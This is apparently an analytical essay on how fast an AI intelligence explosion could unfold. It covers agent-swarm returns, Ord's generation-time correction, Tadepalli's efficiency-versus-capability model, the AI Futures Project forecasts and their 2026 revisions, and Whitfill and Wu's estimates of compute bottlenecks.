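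Amdahl's law limits the gain from adding agents, but not the gain from making them better or faster. In a passage quoted on the blog Noahpinion, Patel estimates that AI already works at about ten times human speed and that an automated researcher, working nights and weekends, could do about 50 times as much in a week as a person. Faster thinking also shortens the sequential part of a project, unless that part consists of waiting for experiments. If thinking took up ten of the 20 sequential days above and became ten times faster, the 20 days would shrink to 11, and the maximum speed-up would rise from five to about nine. A researcher with better judgement might also need fewer rounds of experiments. The 20% is only an example, and nobody has established the corresponding share for AI research.

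### Naam's case against very large swarms

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam accepts that large groups of agents, or swarms, can solve many problems faster, but he doubts that they can solve much harder ones. The essay follows *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, in which he estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

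Naam distinguishes several kinds of diminishing returns to adding agents. Doubling output takes four times as many agents if output grows as the square root of their number, and 1,024 times as many if it grows as their number to the power 0.1. Logarithmic returns are worse in the long run, because each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount of output. He thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse. He notes that a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues instead assumes that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. But "effective" labour can include better researchers as well as more of them, so tests that only add copies of an agent don't refute that assumption.

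An invented example shows why the kind of return matters. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but each doubling takes 50% more research than the one before. With logarithmic returns, every doubling of the workforce adds the same amount to the pace of research. As the pace rises, that fixed amount eventually becomes less than half of it, and from then on each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. Software would keep improving, but there would be no explosion unless something other than the number of researchers also improved.

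Understanding AI describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, which fit much of Naam's argument. Going from one agent to ten brought the largest gain, and adding more brought much less. A hundred agents far outperformed groups of ten and 30 within two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. The larger group's speed is still an important advantage for take-off, because a company that gets the same result sooner can start on the next model sooner.

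The main weakness in Naam's case is that he measures intelligence by how hard a problem a group can solve, whereas the take-off time depends on how fast research proceeds. Test scores also have a maximum, so they must level off even if the agents keep getting more done. His charts extend from a hundred agents to a billion, a factor of ten million. Naam says he would like more experimental data and that the returns may change.

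Toby Ord measures speed more directly. He uses a formula from economics in which the pace of work grows as $n^{\lambda}$, where $n$ is the number of workers and $\lambda$ is 1 if they never get in each other's way. According to Understanding AI, he estimates that $\lambda$ is 0.5 to 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, similar to estimates for human teams. At those values, a hundred agents would work 10 to 25 times as fast as one. In the invented example above, each doubling of the workforce would multiply the pace by 1.4 to 1.6. Since each new improvement takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, progress would slow down at the bottom of Ord's range and accelerate at the top.

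The largest swarm in the news is the one OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Prize problem in Patel's example. About 10,000 agents worked on it at once for 88 hours. Brown said he had no evidence that it took so many, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tested this because such runs are expensive. He gave the use of many agents less than 10% of the credit and thought the underlying model deserved most of it. If Ord's range applied to this work, 1,000 agents would have needed about 12 to 18 days and a single agent between one and six years. This calculation is crude because Ord's estimate is for a different model, but it shows how a swarm could help AI solve a problem much sooner even if it had little effect on whether AI could solve it.

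Researchers from Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, published results in September 2026 that count against Naam's view. Understanding AI reports that teams of agents scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources, and that one task was finished only by a team. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress, and much AI research is of this kind. It is unclear whether the result extends beyond these few examples.

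Naam expects self-sustaining improvement to require conceptual breakthroughs, and he thinks swarms of parallel agents are much better at searching through possible settings than at finding new concepts. Patel thinks patient search can find most of what AI companies need, which would make swarms far more useful. Brown's view is between the two: he doesn't expect swarms to make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, but he hasn't ruled out three times. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on Noahpinion, finds the argument persuasive but isn't sure how much it matters while the models keep improving so quickly.

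### From short tasks to long research

Most of these tests take minutes or hours, but a research programme can last for years. Over that time, coordination could become more valuable, as the agents have more results to share, or harder, as early misunderstandings spread. The evidence from longer projects is hard to interpret. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how the coding company Cursor had a swarm build a web browser from scratch. The browser worked as a proof of concept but fell far short of polished software. Without a single agent attempting the same browser on the same budget, the result is only weak evidence about whether the swarm helped.

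The groups are also much less integrated than the system Yudkowsky had in mind. Their members exchange messages, but they can't merge what they have learned into one mind or redesign the model they all run on. That model stays the same throughout a test, so even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure the advantage of sharing at only one moment. It couldn't show whether the advantage grows as the system improves itself, which is the part of Yudkowsky's argument that leads to a local explosion.

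Copies of one model may share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Separate companies have an advantage in avoiding shared blind spots if their models differ, although he expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how far AI research can run in parallel, and he proposes an experiment in which larger and larger groups of agents try to make NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently within a fixed period. The results would show how large a group can get before extra agents begin to duplicate each other's work, and how far better coordination tools raise that limit. The experiment could also test whether unity speeds up AI research, if some groups shared everything while others split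 into rival teams that kept secrets.

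## Mathematical models of take-off and the lengths they give

Forecasters use mathematical models to try to calculate what happens when AI improves the AI that does the research, because experiments on a fixed AI model can't measure it. Most of these mathematical models adapt Charles Jones's 1995 theory of economic growth, in which ideas get harder to find as research uses up the easy ones.

### The basic model

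Software efficiency is the amount of useful work that AI gets out of a given amount of computing power. If a company doubles it, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Let $A$ be software efficiency and $Q$ the total amount of research done so far. The basic model assumes that

$$A = Q^{r}$$

The exponent $r$, the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. If $r$ is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient. If $r$ is 0.5, research has to quadruple to double efficiency.

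Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. Research effort then rises in step with efficiency. To double efficiency, cumulative research must grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the one before. But each doubling also starts with twice the research effort. The time it takes, compared with the previous doubling, is therefore

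$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

The table applies this to a first doubling of six months, which is an invented figure.

| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 59 months | 321 months |
| 1 | The same | 30 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 24 months | 38 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 17 months | 20 months |

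Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With $r = 0.7$, software keeps improving, but the feedback loop is too weak to cause an intelligence explosion unless something else, such as a growing supply of chips, adds to the research effort.

The table also shows that the definition of superintelligence matters more when $r$ is smaller. If $r$ is 2, defining it as a 1,000-fold gain instead of a 32-fold gain puts its arrival only three months later. If $r$ is 0.7, the same change puts it 22 years later.

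Duplicated work reduces the acceleration. Toby Ord estimates that a swarm of $n$ agents works $n^{\lambda}$ times as fast as one agent, with $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 0.7. The ratio of each doubling time to the last then becomes $2^{\lambda(1/r-1)}$. With $r = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, each doubling takes 81% as long as the last, instead of 71%. The threshold stays at $r = 1$, because economists' estimates of $r$ already include the loss from duplication.

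The value of $r$ also affects whether a small lead grows. Suppose two projects follow the basic model with $r = 2$, share nothing, and start two months apart. When the second project starts, the leader's software is about 1.2 times as efficient as its rival's. By the time the leader has made its 1,000-fold gain, its software is 17 times as efficient. If $r$ were 1, the ratio would stay at about 1.3, and if $r$ were below 1, it would shrink. Yudkowsky's argument that one system could get far ahead of the rest therefore depends on high returns as well as secrecy.

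### Why the equation ends in a vertical line

With $r = 2$, the doublings take 6 months, 4.2 months, 3 months, 2.1 months and so on. This series has infinitely many terms but a finite sum:

$$\frac{6}{1-0.707} \approx 20 \text{ months}$$

Under the equation, efficiency would rise ever faster and become infinite at about 20 months, a point mathematicians call a singularity. This happens because the equation sets no minimum time for a doubling. The 20th doubling would take about six hours, which is far too short to train and test a large new model.

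In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes the quantity will really become infinite. He compares the end point to singularities in physics, which show where a model must break down and something it leaves out take over. The equation might still describe the earlier rise well. If it held for only 17 months, software would already be about 32 times as efficient.

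### Ord's correction for generation time

The basic model assumes that improvement is continuous, with every minute of research immediately making the researchers better. In practice, someone has to design, train and test the better AI before it can help with the next round. In August 2026 Ord added this delay to the mathematics. He defines the generation time as the time one full cycle of self-improvement takes, and shows that a vertical rise is impossible unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

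His argument is simple. Each turn of the loop adds a finite amount to the AI's ability. If no turn can take less than a month, at most twelve turns fit into a year, and twelve finite gains add up to a finite gain. Ability could become infinite by some date only if infinitely many turns came before it. If $T_n$ is the length of turn $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ is the gain it brings, a vertical rise requires both

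$$\sum T_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum \Delta A_n = \infty$$

Turns of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on meet the condition on time, because they add up to two years. Turns of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 year and so on don't, because their total grows without limit, although very slowly. With these turns, the line would never become vertical, even if each turn multiplied ability by a bigger factor than the last. If turns shrink quickly enough, small and diminishing gains would be sufficient to make the line vertical.

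The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of this kind in 1985. In his example, AI takes over the work of doubling computer speeds, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Ord finds the example instructive but points out that chips have needed more and more labour and money to improve, and that new manufacturing methods take time to implement.

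He also identifies a kind of growth that forecasters have neglected, which is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity by a finite date. For example, if a measure of AI ability grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would be about 310 times as high after a year, and it would remain finite on every later date. In the equation that economists usually use, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity by a finite date, so someone relying on that equation could mistake rising growth rates for an approaching singularity.

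The correction affects the mathematics much more than the take-off time. In the example with $r = 2$, if each turn of the loop brings one doubling and takes at least a month, the first six doublings are unaffected and efficiency then doubles every month. A 1,000-fold gain takes 22 months instead of 20, or 34 if the minimum is three months per turn. A forecast of superintelligence within two years could easily depend on whether that minimum is one month or three, but it doesn't depend on a vertical rise.

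Generation times range from seconds for changes to the software around a model, to months for better training methods, to decades for designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, according to Ord. The quickest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of gains unless the slower ones keep up. He suggests governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

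### Ceilings on ability and on speed

A ceiling can stop an intelligence explosion even if the returns are high. The standard way to add one is the logistic equation, in which $k$ is the initial growth rate and $K$ is the ceiling:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1-\frac{A}{K}\right)$$

When $A$ is 1% of the ceiling, growth is almost exponential. At half the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by half, and it approaches zero as $A$ nears the ceiling. It is very hard to estimate the ceiling from early data. Ord uses the same kind of damping for growth that starts faster than exponential.

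Ord lists several possible ceilings on an intelligence explosion. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge and couldn't predict every chaotic system. Our solar system has only one star to supply energy. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have a best possible version that falls well short of what physics allows, and the available data may lack information about some subjects. The explosion could also stall earlier because of limitations in the AI that started it. He criticises discussions that assume an explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, since two explosions could end at very different levels.

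Other ceilings limit speed. If the generation time falls to some minimum and each generation still improves AI by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Ord considers this plausible. In Ord's description, progress is exponential while people do the research. The growth rate rises as AI takes over and generations get shorter, then holds steady once they can't get any shorter, and progress finally levels off.

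Two of his conclusions make forecasting harder. Nobody can tell from the returns over a limited period whether growth will become vertical, because that depends on the returns at every later level. The shape of growth also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo rating scale, but because that scale is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. A measure can even become infinite harmlessly. For example, the average time between an AI's mistakes would become infinite if it stopped making any.

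None of this makes a take-off slow or safe. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

### Keeping cheaper AI apart from smarter AI

In the basic model, enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

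Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of improvement, in capability and in efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. Getting better at a task AI can already do therefore counts as a gain in efficiency.

An explosion on fixed hardware then requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well progress on some tasks makes up for slow progress on others, AI that could do half the tasks would raise total research to at most about six times what people could do alone, even if the AI cost nothing to run. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. Its supply of AI labour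 stays the same while new ideas get harder to find, so progress slows.

Each kind of improvement has its own version of $r$, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli compares two growth rates, measured as continuous annual rates:

$$r_E = \frac{\text{growth in efficiency}}{\text{growth in research labour}} = \frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07$$

For capability, the calculation starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI completes 50% of the time. Tadepalli combines the horizon's growth with an estimate of how research work divides into short and long tasks. Each time the horizon doubles, AI automates about 60% of the work that people still do. After subtracting the growth that comes from more computing power, he gets returns of 3.45.

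Both central estimates are above 1, but $r_E$ is only slightly above. In the basic model, returns of 1.07 would make each doubling about 4% shorter than the last. If the first doubling took six months, a 1,000-fold gain would take about four years. The 95% intervals are wide, at 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence. Efficiency returns were above 1 in 56% of the simulations and capability returns in 85%, but both were above 1 in only 49%. He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. The more reliable result is that efficiency returns were the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Someone who looks only at AI's growing list of skills would therefore tend to overestimate the chance of an explosion.

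The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than all the other inputs combined. Three of the four estimates that Tadepalli pools are close to 1 on the same annual scale, but the fourth is 0.09. It counts only improvements that help models of every size equally, and leaves out those that help larger models more.

Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates of $r$. The last column of the table is the basic model's answer for a six-month first doubling.

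| Basis of the estimate | Central $r$ | Range | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 10 years |
| Tadepalli's efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4 years |
| Computer vision, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 3 years |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 21 months |

The language-model estimate is the most relevant to today's AI, and its whole range is above 1. But every row describes software progress made while people did most of the research and computing power was growing. AI systems doing the research could find different kinds of improvement, and the returns could fall once they had used up the best ones.

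Tadepalli's model counts the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments, which could make an explosion look too easy. It could also make one look too hard, because it never lets AI automate research completely and has no separate role for AI that chooses experiments better than any human.

### The AI 2027 take-off forecast

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), written for the AI 2027 scenario, estimates how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI's help, and then how much AI would speed up the work. It assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and no increase in the computing power used for training.

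| Milestone | Median date | 80% interval | Speed of software progress compared with people alone | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | – | 5 times | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | 250 times | 95 years |
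| Superintelligence | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | 2,000 times | – |

The 4 years in the top row leave out a 15% chance that the superhuman coder could already do all the research.

The step from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one would take 19 years at human speed, nine months at 25 times that speed, and less than one month at 250 times. Because the speed rises during the step, it takes about four months. The whole take-off has a median length of about a year.

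The speed-ups in research are much smaller than the AI's advantage at coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder makes writing code about 100 times faster. Researchers still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next, so research as a whole becomes only five times faster.

The estimates of human research time are largely guesses. For the step from a superintelligent AI researcher to general superintelligence, the 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years. This wide interval is why the forecast can have a median of one year and still give more than a 10% chance that superintelligence doesn't arrive this century. In December 2025 the forecasters added a note that they had relied substantially on intuition because there isn't enough evidence to settle the question.

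### The model that replaced it

At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model that covers the arrival of the automated coder and what follows. It treats research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, as the main source of further acceleration. Once AI can do all the coding, further improvements in coding help less and less, because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. Better taste still helps because the company learns more from each experiment.

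The group asks whether better taste alone could make each doubling of AI's research speed-up quicker than the last. That depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In the median case it doesn't, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, equivalent to $r$ of about 0.8 in the basic model. In the old forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, equivalent to $r = 2$. Doublings got shorter in 38% of the new simulations, but they shortened at least as fast as in the old forecast in only 17%.

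Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. The group based this estimate on how long AI had taken to pass through the human range of ability on various tasks. In the median case each doubling takes longer than the last, but this doesn't rule out superintelligence, because the new model lets computing power keep growing. That growth also makes the model's forecasts less extreme in both directions, since more chips can keep a take-off going when it would have stalled on fixed hardware.

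With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and 43% in under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy, and partly because a company with vast amounts of AI labour could choose research that needs fewer experiments.

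Kokotajlo said he trusted the model less on take-off speed than on dates, because so few people have studied take-off speed. He thought disagreements about how to model a take-off mattered more than the exact values of the inputs.

### How the forecasts moved during 2026

The new model moved the group's median date for full coding automation three to five years later. In one comparison the difference was five years, and about two of those came from assuming that AI has a smaller effect on research before it can do all the coding. The old model left out diminishing returns to software research and had a bug that exaggerated the early speed-up.

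Much of the delay had disappeared by April. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project (2026) also reports that Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, and that their medians for top-expert AI moved about a year and a half closer. Both men now thought that METR's time horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months, instead of every five and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, who cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one.

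*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared events with the original scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the take-off that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the pace was closer to 75%.

The August update changed the dates only slightly. Lifland and colleagues added two ways to predict when the automated coder will arrive, based on company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full coding automation.

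The November revision was much larger. From METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was making progress there about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They then forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

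| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in speed-up per point on a general index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the trend in AI's effect on labour, as staff report it | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

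Keeping only the matching simulations is a reasonable way to learn from a surprising result, but the forecast then depends on a small and unusual part of the original set. If few simulations matched because the model's structure is wrong, the remaining ones may be wrong too. The group got later dates when it also required simulations to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because that implies slower growth since then. It said it had published quickly and might have made errors, but thought they were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

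The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them rely on measurements from Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's total speed-up was between 1.3 and 3 times, with a central estimate of about two, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the total were 1.3 times, AI's contribution would be about 1.2-fold, and much of the surprise would disappear. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the figure.

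Mowshowitz is less confident than the group and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects to using benchmark trends. He says that in OpenAI's internal data, AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts based on METR's tests imply, and that the gap widened between June and October. This is stronger evidence against forecasts that extrapolate the time-horizon trend than against those based on Anthropic's research speed, though a large difference between the two companies would need explaining.

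### Published take-off lengths compared

Davidson's 2023 report, from an earlier generation of models, estimated the combined increase in training compute and algorithmic efficiency needed to take AI from 20% automation to full automation. His settings put AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and the AI Futures Project says that with updated inputs his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

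In 2025 Davidson and Thomas Houlden modelled a software intelligence explosion that follows the full automation of AI research. They estimated $r$ from trends in efficiency, then raised the estimate to 1.2 to allow for AI also becoming more capable. The table below shows what this value gives in the basic model, again with a six-month first doubling. Their own model is more detailed and phases in the effect of automation.

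| Forecast | Start | End | Median or best guess | Range | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can readily automate all of them | 3 years | – | More computing power and better algorithms automate more tasks |
| Davidson and Houlden's $r$ in the basic model | Full automation of AI research | 1,000-fold gain in software efficiency | 3 years | 15 months to thousands of years | Fixed hardware, $r$ of 0.4 to 3.6 |
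| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year | 3 months to over 70 years | Fixed training compute, very large speed-ups from AI |
| AI Futures Model with Lifland's settings, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Over 3 years | 26% under 1 year, 43% under 3 years | Slower gains in taste, growing computing power |
| Lifland's own forecast, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Under 3 years | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 years | As above, plus effects outside the model |
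| Davidson's simple model, in the November 2026 update | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 year | – | Software progress can sustain an explosion |

The forecasts differ partly because they start and stop at different points. Davidson's 2023 forecast of three years leaves out the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. The simple model in his November update starts from the present, so its forecast of one year covers the time both before and after AI can do all the research.

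The AI Futures Project's forecasts from April and December 2025 are easier to compare, because both run from full coding automation to superintelligence. The later forecast is somewhat longer because it starts from an automated coder, which is a lower bar than a superhuman coder. But the group found that its new model was slower even when measured from the superhuman coder, mainly because of its estimate of how quickly research taste improves. Lowering $r$ from 2 to 0.8 in the basic model affects successive doublings in the same way, and lengthens a 1,000-fold gain from 20 months to about 12 years. The new model's take-offs are much faster than that because computing power keeps growing.

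The length of a take-off also depends on its initial speed. If the first doubling took three months instead of six, every figure from the basic model would halve. METR's study is mainly evidence about this speed, because it measured a company where people still directed much of the research. It can't directly measure the returns after AI takes over, which determine whether the doublings get shorter.

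In the AI Futures Model's simulations, take-off tends to be faster when AI starts speeding up research earlier, partly because the group assumed that the rates at which coding and research taste improve are correlated. In December, Kokotajlo wasn't sure that early arrival and a fast take-off go together. He thought a later take-off might be extremely fast, because companies would have accumulated far more computing power by then.

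The November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues imply a good chance that top-expert AI would follow the superhuman AI researcher in less than a year. If Kokotajlo's doubt was justified, METR's measurements are much stronger evidence for the early date than for the short interval after it.

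## Whether limited computing power holds back automated research

The basic model of take-off assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the research done on the same chips. Many people who doubt a fast take-off reject this assumption. They accept that AI may supply an almost unlimited number of researchers, but argue that new training methods must be tested, which takes computing power. If a company has a million AI researchers but its chips can handle only a hundred experiments a week, many of the researchers may have to wait to test their ideas.

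The strength of this objection depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) sets out two views. A larger number of researchers might design experiments more carefully, drop bad ideas sooner and learn more from small tests. Sceptics answer that ideas must eventually pass a test that uses a lot of computing power, however carefully researchers have thought them through.

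### How far extra researchers could speed up research

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. Let $K$ be the computing power a company uses for experiments and $L$ its research labour, human and AI together. Whitfill and Wu combine them with a standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

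$F$ is the effective amount of research, and $\gamma$ is the weight on computing power. When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$.

Suppose the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and the company then gets ten times the labour but no more chips. With an elasticity of 0.5, research speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/10} \approx 1.8$$

With infinite labour, the second term in the denominator disappears and the speed-up is 2. The table gives the results for other elasticities.

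| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No ceiling |

The elasticity makes little difference at first. Ten times the labour speeds up research by a factor of 1.8 to 4.6, depending on the elasticity, so a company in the early stages of automation couldn't easily tell which value applied to it. With a thousand times the labour, the possible speedups differ by a factor of more than 150.

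The ceiling also depends on the weight. For elasticities below 1 it is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

If the company divides its budget efficiently, $\gamma$ is the share that it initially spends on computing power. With an elasticity of 0.5, a company that spends a quarter of its research budget on computing power could speed up research at most fourfold, and one that spends three-quarters could speed it up by at most a third. These figures all assume that researchers never duplicate each other's work. If duplication made the pace of research grow only as $F^{0.6}$, the ceiling of 16 would drop to about 5.

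A ceiling on research speed matters because software improvements get harder to find. In the basic model with returns to research of 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, a 1,000-fold gain in software efficiency takes about three years. If research could never exceed 16 times its starting pace, the same gain would take about 13 years, even if the company reached that pace on the first day. With a ceiling of twice the starting pace, it would take about a century. Companies would add chips long before then, but the gains would then no longer come from software alone.

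Whitfill and Wu work out when software alone could cause an intelligence explosion. In their notation, $\phi$ describes how the current level of software affects the search for the next improvement. If $\phi$ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. The exponent $\lambda$ allows for duplicated work and is at most 1. Software progress then accelerates without limit only if

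$$\begin{cases} \phi > 1 & \text{when } \sigma < 1 \\ \phi + (1-\gamma)\lambda > 1 & \text{when } \sigma = 1 \\ \phi + \lambda > 1 & \text{when } \sigma > 1 \end{cases}$$

When the elasticity is below 1, the gains from adding AI labour soon reach a limit, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas become easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think it fairly implausible that ideas will, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

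When the elasticity is above 1, the usual condition applies, that the returns to research must exceed 1. When it is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but with equal weights the returns must exceed 2, because research input grows only half as fast as labour. The central estimate for language models that Tadepalli collected, 1.89, would fall just short.

### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu inferred the elasticity from the way AI companies responded to prices. Suppose salaries double relative to the price of computing power. A company that can easily use chips in place of people will buy a lot more computing power per employee, and a company that can't will keep the ratio about the same. If $H$ is the number of employees, $w$ their pay and $p$ the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs will follow

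$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

If pay doubled relative to the price of computing power, the company would use about six times as much computing power per employee with an elasticity of 2.58, and the same amount as before with an elasticity of zero.

They fitted this equation to 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. The data start in 2014 for DeepMind and 2016 for OpenAI, but there are only a few observations for the other two companies. The pay figures come from financial statements, job advertisements and salary websites, and the price of computing power is based on what cloud providers charged to rent chips.

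This first version gave an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 when estimated using simulations. Even with the larger error, the estimate is clearly above 1, which would mean that AI labour could replace computing power quite easily.

But the first version treats a calculation in 2014 as equivalent to one in 2024. Researchers who want to improve a huge model may have to test their ideas on models nearly as large, so the cost of a useful experiment rises with the size of the best models. The second version therefore replaces computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

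$$E = x\,\frac{K}{K_{\text{train}}}$$

$K_{\text{train}}$ is the computing power that the company uses to train its main models, and $x$ adjusts for what researchers can learn from smaller runs. If they can draw reliable conclusions from a run one-thousandth of full size, $x$ is 1,000. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 in the simulations. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would contribute nothing without extra experiments.

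A hypothetical example shows how the same history can support both results. A company starts by spending $100 million each on researchers and on computing power for research. Some years later, salaries are the same and each calculation costs a tenth as much, but a frontier model takes a hundred times as many calculations to train. A full-size experiment therefore costs ten times as much. The company now spends $200 million on researchers and $1 billion on computing power.

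If computing power is measured in calculations, the company bought 100 times as much while its number of people doubled. Computing power per person rose 50-fold as its relative price fell tenfold, which gives an elasticity of about 1.7. If computing power is measured in full-size experiments, the $1 billion buys no more than the original $100 million did, because each experiment costs ten times as much. The number of experiments per person only halved despite that increase, which gives an elasticity of about 0.3. The company apparently replaced people with calculations as calculations became cheaper, but was unwilling to replace experiments with people as experiments became more expensive.

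The real companies' history was similar. Whitfill and Wu explain that the price of computing power fell dramatically compared with wages, while the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same period, the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power. This suggests that computing power easily replaces other inputs if we use the first price, but that little else can replace it if we use the second.

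They also repeated both estimates with different data and methods. The standard errors are in brackets.

| Data or method | Elasticity with computing power | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
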